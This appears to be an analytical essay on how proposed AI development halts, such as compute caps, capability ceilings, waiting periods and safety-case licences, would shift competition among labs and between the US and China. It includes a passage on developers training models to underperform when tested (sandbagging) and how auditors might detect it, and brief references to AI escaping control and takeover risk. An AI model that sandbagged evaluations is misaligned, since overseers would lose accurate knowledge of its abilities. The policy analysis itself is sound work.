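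Governments would look for existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections at short notice, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could interview them and watch for signs of secret work.

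For the most advanced developers, the draft's ceiling would work more like a standstill. Its limit is one-hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply, and it allows continued use of existing models. The leading laboratories would keep models that no newcomer could legally reproduce by the same methods. A close follower would also keep its models but could not close the gap. An entrant could afford the largest legal run, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, but the resulting model would be far weaker than those already on sale.

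Better algorithms would normally help the entrant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training, which are that more developers can reach a given level and that the same investment buys better performance. A ceiling on capability would block further gains for developers already at the limit, while others could still reach it more cheaply. The draft agreement's limits on research would slow both effects. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs use approved methods, which protects the ban but removes an entrant's best hope of winning with a new idea.

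The agreement would also give the two leading countries lasting political power. The United States and China would form its first executive council, and other powerful states might join later. The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had years of success solving alignment problems. A country without a frontier laboratory would face the same rules but have little say over when they ended.

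### A ceiling on capability

OpenAI's proposal would set a ceiling on what a model can do, however much compute went into it. Its suggested measure, perplexity, depends on the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens that actually come next in a text. For a text of N tokens, to which the model assigned probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so the rule would forbid models from scoring below a set number. An auditor could test every model on the same private text, after adjusting for differences in how developers split text into tokens.

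If the measure worked, the leader would stop at the limit and the others would catch up, the close follower first. But the leader would reach each threshold first and could be the first to show the safeguards needed to pass it, so it might resume development before the follower caught up.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Each of these flaws would help some developers more than others. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a leader with better methods and more chips could keep improving after reaching the limit, even as its followers matched its official score. A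 dishonest developer could game the limit by making its model slightly worse at predicting text without harming the skills that customers pay for. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate.

The AI Futures Project would instead use something like Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, with some private tests and perhaps more weight on abilities that speed up AI research. Developers could still train a model to underperform when tested. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which would reveal hidden ability, and by searching the company's research for attempts to train it to fail. Who had to stop would also depend on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed American models by much more on Epoch AI's index than on Artificial Analysis', so a ceiling at the American level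 would have left Moonshot more room to advance under Epoch AI's.

### Limits on speed

Under Amodei's waiting period, a developer could finish and sell a new model but would have to wait before using it to improve later frontier models. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a qualified agency extend the period substantially. Evaluators inside the company would have to check which models its staff and AI agents were using, and for what. The rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements, unless the agency added them up.

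Lifland generously assumes that the rule would cover every improvement. He estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence.

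A waiting period also changes who has the best research assistant. Suppose that a follower's newest model matches the one the leader had L months ago, and that the leader must wait w months before using a new model for research. If the rule does not bind the follower, the leader's best permitted model is ahead of the follower's by

L − w months.

In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public American model. A 60-day wait would reduce the American advantage in research tools to 33 days, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to three. Leaders that keep stronger models in-house start with a larger advantage. If a waiting period binds all the leading laboratories equally, the first to finish a model also finishes waiting first, so the wait has much less effect on their order.

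The AI Futures Project would go further and allow only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. If the rule bound only American companies, Chinese laboratories that trailed by four to eight months could use research models one to five months more advanced than those their American rivals could use. The Chinese laboratories would still have fewer chips, so they would not necessarily make faster progress. The United States would need a large advantage in compute, or Chinese agreement, to keep such a rule for long.

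Among American companies, the nine-month rule would mainly remove the benefit of having a secret model, because the leader would probably sell a new model to the public before the rule let the company use it for research. The AI Futures Project regards this as an advantage because society would have more time to react. Followers and entrants could use the same nine-month-old models as the leader, if the leader's terms of sale allowed it. But a leader might delay selling a new model to keep foreign rivals from using it first.

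Auditors would have to judge whether each use of an AI model counted as AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. It likes that the rule adjusts to the pace of progress, since being limited to a nine-month-old model is a severe handicap when progress is fast but a mild one when it is slow. Anyone who doubts that AI will soon accelerate its own development should therefore expect the rule to hinder companies only slightly.

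*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to limit speed. A regulator learns about a technology both by letting it grow and by waiting to see its effects, but growth cannot be reversed and waiting delays the benefits. The firm developing the technology may know more than the regulator, and may gain more or suffer less from it than society does. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Under the paper's assumptions, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

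The model has one regulator and one firm, so it cannot show how a speed limit affects a race. In the model, a firm may go slower than the limit to wait for information, but a firm with a rival close behind has less freedom to do that. A regulator of several firms would also have to choose between one moving ceiling for all of them and a separate speed limit for each. In the worked example, the follower would catch up in a year under a shared ceiling that started at the leader's level and rose by 5 points a month, but would stay 60 points behind if each firm had its own limit of 5 points a month.

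### Limits on research compute

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. The main proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that helps make models more capable, including training. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% for customers would cut research to about 20% and raise the customer share to about 51%. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year.

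Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. An independent auditor would verify these reports. Dean and Larsen concede on the proposal's website that the basic method would not work if a company were under strong pressure to cheat, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

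A percentage cap sets the same limit for every company but leaves the one with the most chips ahead. The table compares four imaginary companies that each now use 64% of their compute for capabilities research.

| Company | Total chips | For research now | Under a 15% cap | Under a flat cap of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,000,000 | 640,000 | 150,000 | 60,000 |
| Close follower | 400,000 | 256,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
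| Distant follower | 50,000 | 32,000 | 7,500 | 32,000 |
| Entrant | 5,000 | 3,200 | 750 | 3,200 |

Under the percentage cap, the leader still has two and a half times as many research chips as the close follower. The flat cap makes them equal and doesn't restrict the two smaller companies. felipecalerof favours a cap on each company's total research compute, with a limit on single training runs as a backstop. A tax would begin at a compute level high enough to spare small firms and rise as a company approaches the cap. felipecalerof notes that such a cap would bind only the leaders and let followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. Companies would also have a reason to split into several legal entities, each with its own allowance, so a regulator would have to count related firms together.

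The percentage cap also favors companies with many customers. Under a 15% cap, a company that wants 15 more chips for research has to buy 100 and find other work for the remaining 85. A company with customers waiting can rent out that capacity at a profit. One with a promising research team but few customers would have to cut its prices, give the chips to safety work or leave them idle. If each chip cost $10,000 a year and the other 85 earned nothing, each research chip would effectively cost about $67,000 a year. An entrant that has not released a product would be worst off, unless the rule exempted it.

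Meta shows why a follower might like such a rule. Leicht recounts that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might shift more of its compute from research to serving users. Leicht adds that cynics might note Meta is generally better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A company with strong distribution and weaker research gives up less than its rivals when everyone does less research. That does not make the suggestion insincere or the policy bad, but a regulator can infer little from Meta's willingness to accept a cap about how much Anthropic would lose under one.

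Much also depends on what counts as a company's compute. If Google could count the chips its cloud business rents to others, its 15% would be a share of a much larger total than a laboratory without a cloud business has. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes in rules based on it. Leicht similarly thinks limits on inputs would be fairly easy to game.

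A fixed cap on the share of compute used for research slows research most at the start. If a company's chips doubled every nine months, as the world's AI capacity has done, cutting the research share from 64% to 15% would set its research compute back by about nineteen months. After those nineteen months, it would have as many research chips as before the cut, and the number would keep growing at the old rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 modelling paper, ties progress to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that models can complete. The paper's model excludes acceleration from software alone. Under that model, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to slow progress permanently.

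In August the AI Futures Project suggested stricter rules that would start once AI could fully automate software engineering. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. The group assumes that discoveries from the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute for capabilities research would. Auditors with wide access to each company would check how it divided its compute, and companies would promise not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data from other firms.

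Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used the published share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. Followers and entrants would therefore gain from the leader's spending. The leader could protect its secrets by keeping its newest methods out of published experiments, but the group worries that this would make the research less useful. It suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5% and raising it if the system works.

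The customer minimum also affects how much a safety minimum slows the race. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single laboratory that can take extra compute for safety from either customers or capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In one simulation, this still cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, because the laboratory learned more about safety before the dangerous stage. If several rivals did the same, their technical ranking might hardly change, but those with the most customers would lose the most revenue. With a 70% minimum for customers, they would have to take the compute from research instead.

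elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research at once, while a wait matters more in the long run. For competition, the combination would leave the advantage in chips largely intact but shrink the advantage from secret models. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, mentions another possibility, which is to limit research compute to 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026. If each company's own spending set its limit, a company founded in 2027 would have no allowance at all.

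### Licences and safety cases

Under a gate, a developer may take the next step once it has satisfied a regulator or auditor, usually with a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape control. A gate sets no fixed level or speed. Under Amodei's November outline, the government could block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release, following a clear administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

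Large laboratories have the safety staff, test equipment and money to comply, so they could prepare a convincing safety case sooner. felipecalerof suggests letting a company use more research compute if a regulator approves its safety case. That would reward useful safety work, but a company that could already afford a good safety team would also get more compute to extend its lead. A close follower with fewer specialists could build an equally safe model and still wait longer for approval. If the regulator published successful safety cases, followers could copy them, and the first applicant would bear most of the cost.

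The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option would limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. Outside assessors would estimate that risk for the coming period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. The group's example is an average limit of 1% a month for each of three frontier companies. It calls this enormously high and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But it assumes an unrestricted race would carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, which the limit might reduce to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

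This limit would create a new reason to keep entrants out. Three companies, each allowed a 1% risk a month, would create a total monthly risk of about 3%. If a fourth joined and the government kept the total the same, each could have only 0.75%. The three existing companies would have to slow down or persuade the regulator to refuse the newcomer. But the limit could also let a follower advance while a reckless leader waited, since a follower with old models and good security might use little of its allowance.

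Favouritism is a greater danger under a gate than under a compute cap. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so assessors would have to judge without firm principles. They could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, or approve dangerous models under commercial pressure and make them seem safe. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the risk of unequal treatment in its own proposal. An official who disliked a company could call its safety case weak, and the company would struggle to prove bias. Under a compute cap, an official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare the company's actual compute with the permitted amount.

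IFP, an American think tank, would restrict AI development only when it becomes dangerous. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research create severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff towards customers, safety research or defences against misuse. IFP wants any such policy to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries or creating a new regulatory apparatus that concentrates power within a few companies. The policy would not change anyone's position until a company crossed a threshold. The leader would probably face restrictions first, and a close follower could then gain on it until the follower crossed the threshold too.

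Leicht expects policymakers without a prepared plan to choose something much cruder in an emergency, such as closing one or two laboratories. The companies left open would gain far more from such closures than from any of the designs above.

### What export controls change

If only American companies slow down, export controls determine how long they can do so without losing their advantage. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and considers it more important than a lead of a few months. More chips speed up research and let a country put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces.

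If American and Chinese companies both spent 64% of their compute on capabilities research, and a cap then cut the American share to 15%, the American advantage in research compute would fall from 9:1 to about 2:1. It would disappear if the ratio of total American to Chinese compute fell below 4.3:1, for instance because of smuggling or a successful Chinese chip industry. With a 5% cap, China would have about 40% more research compute than the United States even if the total ratio stayed at 9:1. Counting the benefits of published safety research as another 5% of American compute would put the United States back in front, by about 1.4:1, but Chinese laboratories could read that research too.

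Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If three American companies split the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have three times as much compute as a single Chinese project. Under a 15% cap, each would have only about 70% as much research compute as the Chinese project. An antitrust exemption that let the companies pool their research would solve that problem but create the kind of alliance their smaller rivals fear.

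Export controls help the United States in a different way under each design. During a one-sided pause, they make a Chinese follower take longer to catch up. During a waiting period, they limit how many copies of a newer research model Chinese laboratories can run. Under a ceiling, they determine how soon China reaches the limit. In a standstill, they don't immediately change who is ahead, but they determine who can restart faster. A licensing system that covers only American models also depends on export controls to protect the national lead. Mowshowitz lists the three bills Amodei backs to restrain China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

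The same controls could make China less willing to join. A joint ceiling allows a country that is behind to advance up to the limit, but the country gains little from this if it cannot buy the chips it needs. The draft by Scher and colleagues would direct export controls mainly at states outside the agreement and could offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Joining might then improve China's supply of chips, although they would be subject to inspection. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as suitable for verification, but notes that it is contested because some countries already control exports of key hardware. Controls that lead buyers to use smugglers also leave more chips unregistered, which makes them harder for inspectors to count.

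### What open weights change

Models that anyone can download help entrants under almost every kind of halt. In a standstill, an entrant can immediately use the best published model, even if it is barred from training its own. Negotiators would have to decide whether a laboratory may publish the weights of a model it finished before the freeze. Publishing them could bring distant followers up to that model's level in a day without any new training. A ban on publication would deny followers that chance and leave the leader with its closed model.

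A compute ceiling has to specify how to count further training of an existing model. An entrant might take an open model trained with 10²⁶ operations and add just under 10²⁴ of its own. If the rule counted only the new operations, the entrant could legally build something much stronger than it could from scratch. If the rule counted all of them, it would stop most adaptation of large open models, including harmless business use. A capability ceiling would avoid this problem because it would be based on tests of the finished model, but nobody could test every copy that users had altered at home.

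Waiting periods are hard to apply to open models, because a developer can stop its own staff from using a new model for research but cannot stop outsiders who have downloaded it. A Chinese laboratory could use a new American open model on the day of its release, while the company that made it waited two or nine months. American developers would then have a reason to keep their weights closed, which would also prevent American start-ups from using them.

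A minimum share for customers would penalise open developers less visibly. When people run an open model on their own chips, the developer does not supply the computing power, so that use would not count towards its 70%. A company with widely used open models could therefore fail the test while a closed competitor with fewer users passed. Regulators could give credit for outside use, but they would have to estimate it. Under a licence, the open developer also could not withdraw the model if its approval lapsed.

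### Who can hide a violation

How much a company could hide within a 6% error depends on its size. If the error means 6% of all the company's chips, the leader in the example could hide 60,000, as many as the close follower may use for research in total. A distant follower could hide only 3,000. Allowing every company the same percentage error would therefore let the leader hide the most chips. Auditors could reduce this advantage by spending more effort on the largest companies or by setting the permitted error as a number of chips rather than a percentage.

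Some companies are also easier to monitor than others. A laboratory that rents its chips leaves records with a cloud company, whereas one that owns its data centres controls its own records. Dean and Larsen would eventually have companies report the compute figures in financial disclosures or under a legal duty, so that they faced real liability for false ones. If that liability came only from the disclosure rules for companies listed on a stock exchange, it would deter those companies more than private ones.

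States can hide more than companies can, so an international agreement needs stronger checks than a domestic rule. IFP warns that relying only on domestic enforcement could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. It recommends building a fully verifiable data centre as a trial and improving American intelligence agencies' ability to monitor foreign compute without cooperation.

An American company that secretly broke a joint rule would have to trust thousands of employees not to tell journalists or Congress. A Chinese company acting with its government's approval might face less risk of exposure. But China could also suspect a secret American military project. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume the other is hiding chips, so they reject a system based on voluntary declarations.

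The designs differ in how much room they leave for cheating. Under a complete stop to training, inspectors only have to check whether large clusters are training anything. Under a compute cap, they also have to distinguish research from other work, and under a waiting period, they have to know what employees asked a particular model to do. A safety case can depend on intentions and predictions that no instrument can measure. The finer the distinction a rule makes, the more it favours a party willing to cheat and good at hiding it. A cautious leader facing a secretive follower may therefore prefer a cruder and more burdensome rule to one that would work better if everyone were honest.

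### The designs compared

The table assumes that everyone the rule covers obeys it. "Gains" and "loses" refer to a party's position relative to the others, not to its profits or safety.

| Halt | Leader | Close follower | Distant follower | Entrant | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in the leader's country only | Loses to foreign rivals, keeps its lead at home | Gains if foreign, frozen if domestic | Gains slowly if foreign | Free abroad, shut out at home | Chip controls that slow foreign followers |
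| Standstill | Keeps its rank | Loses its chance to overtake | Stays far behind | Shut out of training | Publication of existing weights; secret training |
| Ceiling at 10²⁴ operations | Keeps stronger existing models | Keeps its models but cannot close the gap | Can rise, but not to the frontier | Can train weak models cheaply | Further training of open models; hidden chips |
| Ceiling on capability | Stops first | Soon draws level | Draws level later | Can rise if it has the money | A poor measure that lets the leader keep improving |
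| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Loses some advantage in research tools | Gains if exempt | Gains a little | Unaffected until it nears the frontier | Length of the wait; foreign use of new open models |
| Nine-month rule | Loses the benefit of secret models | Gains, most of all if foreign and exempt | Gains access to equal research tools | Gains access to equal research tools | The follower's shortage of chips; hidden use of new models |
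| 15% cap on capabilities research | Keeps its advantage in chips | Gains only if it sells well or is exempt | Loses if it has few customers | Loses unless exempt | American compute advantage; how companies count their chips |
| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Keeps its customers but shares more research | Gains from published research | Gains from published research, but may lack customers | Gains knowledge, struggles with the 70% | Whether use of open models counts |
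| Flat cap on research compute | Loses its advantage in chips | Draws level in research compute | Gains | Gains | Companies that split up to multiply their allowance |
| Licence or safety case | Gains from its safety staff, but faces the gate first | Gains if it can copy approved cases, loses if approval is slow | Free until it needs a licence | Faces a high barrier at the frontier | Official favouritism; rules that open models cannot meet |

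## Whether a halt can be neutral

Both charges would lose most of their force if governments could find a halt that helped nobody. Such a halt would have competitive neutrality, which means that it would leave the parties' relative positions unchanged by some stated measure. There are at least five measures to choose from:

- the ranking, or who is ahead of whom
- the capability gap, in points on some scale
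- the time lead, in months
- each party's chance of winning, for instance by being first to automate AI research
- the loss that each party suffers from the halt

### Measures that disagree

A halt can preserve the ranking but change the size of the lead. In the worked example, the leader has 600 points, the follower has 540, and both gain 10 a month. If the leader alone stopped for five months, its lead would shrink from 60 points to 10.

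The capability gap and the time lead are harder to preserve together. If G is the gap and v is the number of points the follower gains each month, the time lead is

L = G / v.

A halt that changes the follower's speed must therefore change the gap, the time lead or both. When both ran at half speed, for example, the gap stayed the same but the time lead doubled. Keeping the lead at six months would require the gap to shrink to 30 points, which would happen if the leader waited for six months while the follower gained 5 points a month. The leader could then object that it had lost half its advantage in points.

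Meanwhile, the popular measure, "months behind", would rise from six to nine, because after six months at half speed the follower would have 570 points, which the leader had reached nine months earlier.

A standstill preserves both the gap and the time lead if the parties later resume at their old speeds, but it can still change their finances. Suppose each party has to take 100,000 chips off training, and only the leader has customers waiting to use them. At $2 per chip-hour, the leader would earn about $880 million from its chips in six months, while the follower would earn nothing from its own. The leader could spend that money on preparing for the restart.

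A standstill can also change each side's chance of winning. Suppose the race ends when the leader reaches 700 points, ten months from now, unless the follower first finds an idea good enough to overtake it. If the follower has a 3% chance of finding one each month, its chance of winning is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A six-month ban on training gives it sixteen months to search, which raises its chance to about 39%. The chance stays at 26% only if the ban also stops the search for ideas, which is the part of AI development that is hardest for inspectors to see.

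Growth in compute can shorten a lead during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the follower resumed development at the start of a pause, it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stayed halted. If it resumed in the 24th month, it would need only 5.74 months. Two governments could therefore keep their pause for two years and still leave the leader with about half as much time to respond if the follower then broke it.

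If a fair halt is one that causes equal losses, its fairness depends on whether losses are measured in dollars or as a share of sales. A halt that cost every company 5% of its sales would take $3 billion from one with sales of $60 billion and $100 million from one with sales of $2 billion. The percentages are equal, but the smaller company may be the one that goes bankrupt. Each company also knows its own losses best. Constantin reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which outsiders would struggle to check.

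### The baseline problem

Even if the parties agreed on one measure, they would have to choose a baseline. A halt could be neutral relative to their positions when it starts, or relative to the positions they would have reached without it.

Suppose a six-month halt keeps the gap at 60 points. A follower that had begun to gain 20 points a month would have caught up with the leader in that time, so it can say that the halt deprived it of 60 points. A leader whose models were about to speed up their own development, as in the earlier example, would have extended its lead to about 130 points, so it can say that the halt deprived it of about 70. Both can call the halt biased at the same time, because each is relying on its own forecast and the halt prevents anyone from finding out which forecast was right.

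The United States and China could have this argument today. American officials could point to an estimate, cited by The Decoder, that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in chips, while Chinese officials could point to their models' gains on popular tests through 2026. Anthropic writes that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage, which treats the existing lead as something the country is entitled to keep. A Chinese laboratory that expected to close the gap would be unlikely to accept that premise.

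Present positions are a more practical baseline than hypothetical ones, because testers can examine existing models. Each party has an incentive to exaggerate what it would have achieved without a halt, and nobody can verify those claims. But present positions are not a fair baseline, because they favour whoever is at a peak when the halt begins, such as a company that has just released a model while its rival's is a month from completion.

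Given the disagreements over measures and baselines, no halt is likely to satisfy every party by the measure that party prefers, but it does not follow that all halts are equally unfair. If both parties expected to keep the same speed, a complete standstill that also stopped research and the build-up of chips would preserve the ranking, the gap, the time lead and the chance of winning. A pause by the leader alone would preserve none of these for long. Continuing the race would also change the parties' positions if AI accelerates its own development, because the gap would more than double in six months. A critic who rejects a halt for changing those positions should therefore object to the race for the same reason.

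### Remedies and their costs

Governments could try to correct a halt's unequal effects instead of looking for a neutral halt. One way is to set a limit that rises over time, as OpenAI has proposed. OpenAI would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and would loosen later ones partly as people's own abilities grow. Whenever the leader waited at a limit, followers would still gain on it. A regulator could prevent this by giving the follower a lower limit, set at the level the leader had reached six months before. That would preserve the time lead exactly, but it would also write the leader's advantage into law.

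Tradable allowances come from pollution control, where a regulator sets a total, distributes permits and lets companies sell the ones they do not need. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose such a system for AI, to save energy and help smaller companies rather than to improve safety. Their cap covers only the computing that serves customers, because they think a general cap on development would be harsh and would damage research. Using permits to enforce a halt would go well beyond their proposal.

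Who gains depends on how permits are distributed. Under "grandfathering", each company receives permits for a fixed fraction of its past use, which preserves the ratio between companies and rewards those that used the most. Under "benchmarking", which Bornstein and Bedi prefer, a company's permits depend on its output, an efficiency standard and an adjustment that the regulator could lower to punish monopolistic conduct. They reject equal shares because OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would probably have to serve fewer people.

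Their model shows why economists like permits. A company weighs the better performance it gets from more computing against a cost of a per unit and a permit price of b. It uses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

units of computing, where k describes how quickly extra computing reduces a model's errors. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company without a cap uses 10 units. A permit price of 0.03 cuts this to 5. The number of permits the company received does not appear in the formula. If it received 8, it sells 3, and if it received 3, it buys 2. A regulator could therefore compensate a company with extra permits without increasing the amount of computing.

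This would probably not work in a race, where the value of a company's computing depends on how much its rivals have. A leader might buy permits just to keep them from a follower, and a government afraid of its rival would not sell at any price. Carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but 100,000 chips may be more dangerous in one frontier laboratory than spread across ten weaker ones. Bornstein and Bedi would also let companies save unused permits for later years, but under a safety cap, a company could then use its saved permits for one enormous training run.

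Compensation could also persuade a party that would otherwise lose to agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a trailing country could offer concessions to a leader reluctant to join a treaty. For companies, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests subsidies and the right to buy shares in a joint international project. Under this proposal, only the project could train very large models meant to automate AI research or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Other companies could still develop and sell advanced models for permitted purposes, and countries outside the project would have access to many of those capabilities, so both would have less reason to race. Forethought acknowledges that someone might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one by training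 it further.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes furthest in sharing. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarizes it as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up near the frontier. Nothing in the plan is meant to preserve the leader's position. In return, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the United States and China could both take the time they need without worrying that the other would cut corners and race ahead. That is a large benefit, but to get it a leader has to give up the position it was afraid of losing. Offering money would threaten the leader less, but money makes up for lost revenue much better than for lost security.

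Rules for restarting could stop a halt from favouring whoever was ready when it ended. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global halt that would last until the field was justifiably confident that progress could resume without catastrophic risk. In it, Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for resuming, including strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. Restarting through a single project would eliminate the ranking that existed between the sides before the halt. If governments wanted to preserve that ranking, they would have to agree on how fast each side could resume as well as when, for instance by limiting each side at first to the compute it had when the halt began.

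The leader can lose its advantage by seeking approval to restart. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that assessors may need to see a developer's secret methods to judge whether its next model is safe. A national regulator can keep those methods from other companies, but an international body might employ people who work for the rival government, so the leader would expect its methods to leak. If they did, it would lose its advantage in algorithms even though it had agreed only to pause.

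A party may also doubt that a halt will ever end. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal online conversation, a contributor to Anima Labs who writes as antra argues that politics would make it virtually impossible to lift a pause. Rational parties would foresee this, and the reward for cheating would be very large, so antra expects someone to break a ban on training within three or four years. antra offers little evidence for that figure. Still, a leader that expects a temporary halt to become permanent will judge it as permanent. A fixed expiry date would reassure the leader, but the halt might then end while the danger remained.

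Another remedy is to settle the terms before anyone knows whom they will hurt. The idea is borrowed from political philosophy, where John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in society. For example, two laboratories could agree that whichever one leads next year must stop for six months. Suppose the added safety is worth 9 to each laboratory and the leader loses 12 by stopping. If each has an even chance of leading, each expects to gain 9 − 0.5 × 12 = 3 and should sign. A laboratory that knows it will lead expects 9 − 12 = −3 and would refuse, as would one that puts its chance of leading above 75%.

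The remedy suits American laboratories, which often overtake one another, better than it suits the United States and China, which both know who is ahead. Even among laboratories, the one that turned out to be ahead would want to withdraw, so the agreement would have to be binding.

### Mutual benefit as a different test

People who think a race could kill everyone may regard neutrality as the wrong test. If the danger is shared, each party only needs to prefer the halt to the race, even if the other gains more. In Carlsmith's example, a race to superintelligence carries a 50% risk of extinction if your country wins and a 60% risk if its rival wins, compared with 10% if neither country rushes.

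A simplified version, with invented values, shows how unequal an acceptable halt can be. A race carries a 50% risk of extinction whoever wins, and a joint halt carries a 10% risk. Each side values surviving as the leader at 100, surviving with its rival in the lead at 40, and extinction at 0. The current leader has an 80% chance of winning the race. The halt lets the follower catch up, so each side then has an even chance of leading.

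| | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.5 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40) = 44 | 0.5 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40) = 26 |
| Unequal halt | 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 63 | 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 63 |

The leader gives up most of its advantage but still gains 19, while the follower gains 37. These values already include how much each side minds losing to the other, so deducting more for relative gains would count that concern twice.

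Neither side would want to break this halt, because a country that raced alone and was certain to win would get 0.5 × 100 = 50, less than 63. Carlsmith compares such a situation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, so each will hunt it if the other does. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side races only if it expects the other to, so telling everyone that the other side is bound to cheat can help cause the race.

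If both sides believe that the race carries a 20% risk instead of 50%, and nothing else changes, the race is worth 0.8 × 88 = 70.4 to the leader, and the halt is still worth 63. The leader refuses the halt, because the extra safety no longer makes up for the lost lead. The follower would get only 41.6 from the race and still wants the halt. Enforcement would not solve this, since the leader prefers the race even to a halt that everyone obeys.

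The leader would accept a more neutral halt that left its chance of winning at 80%, which would be worth about 79 to it. Both sides prefer a halt to the race as long as it leaves the leader's chance between about 64% and 89%. So the halt need not be exactly neutral in this example, but it fails if it is too far from neutral. The follower could also offer the leader a concession in return for the even-chance halt. The follower gains 21.4 from that halt and the leader loses 7.4, so a concession worth 10 to both sides would leave each better off than racing.

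The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees similarly finds that even a country with an 80% chance of winning might join a treaty, given plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of doom. *Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that mutual restraint benefits both countries, and that the gains could pay for verification. But it finds that each country would still have an incentive to advance in secret, so the stag hunt may be too optimistic a model.

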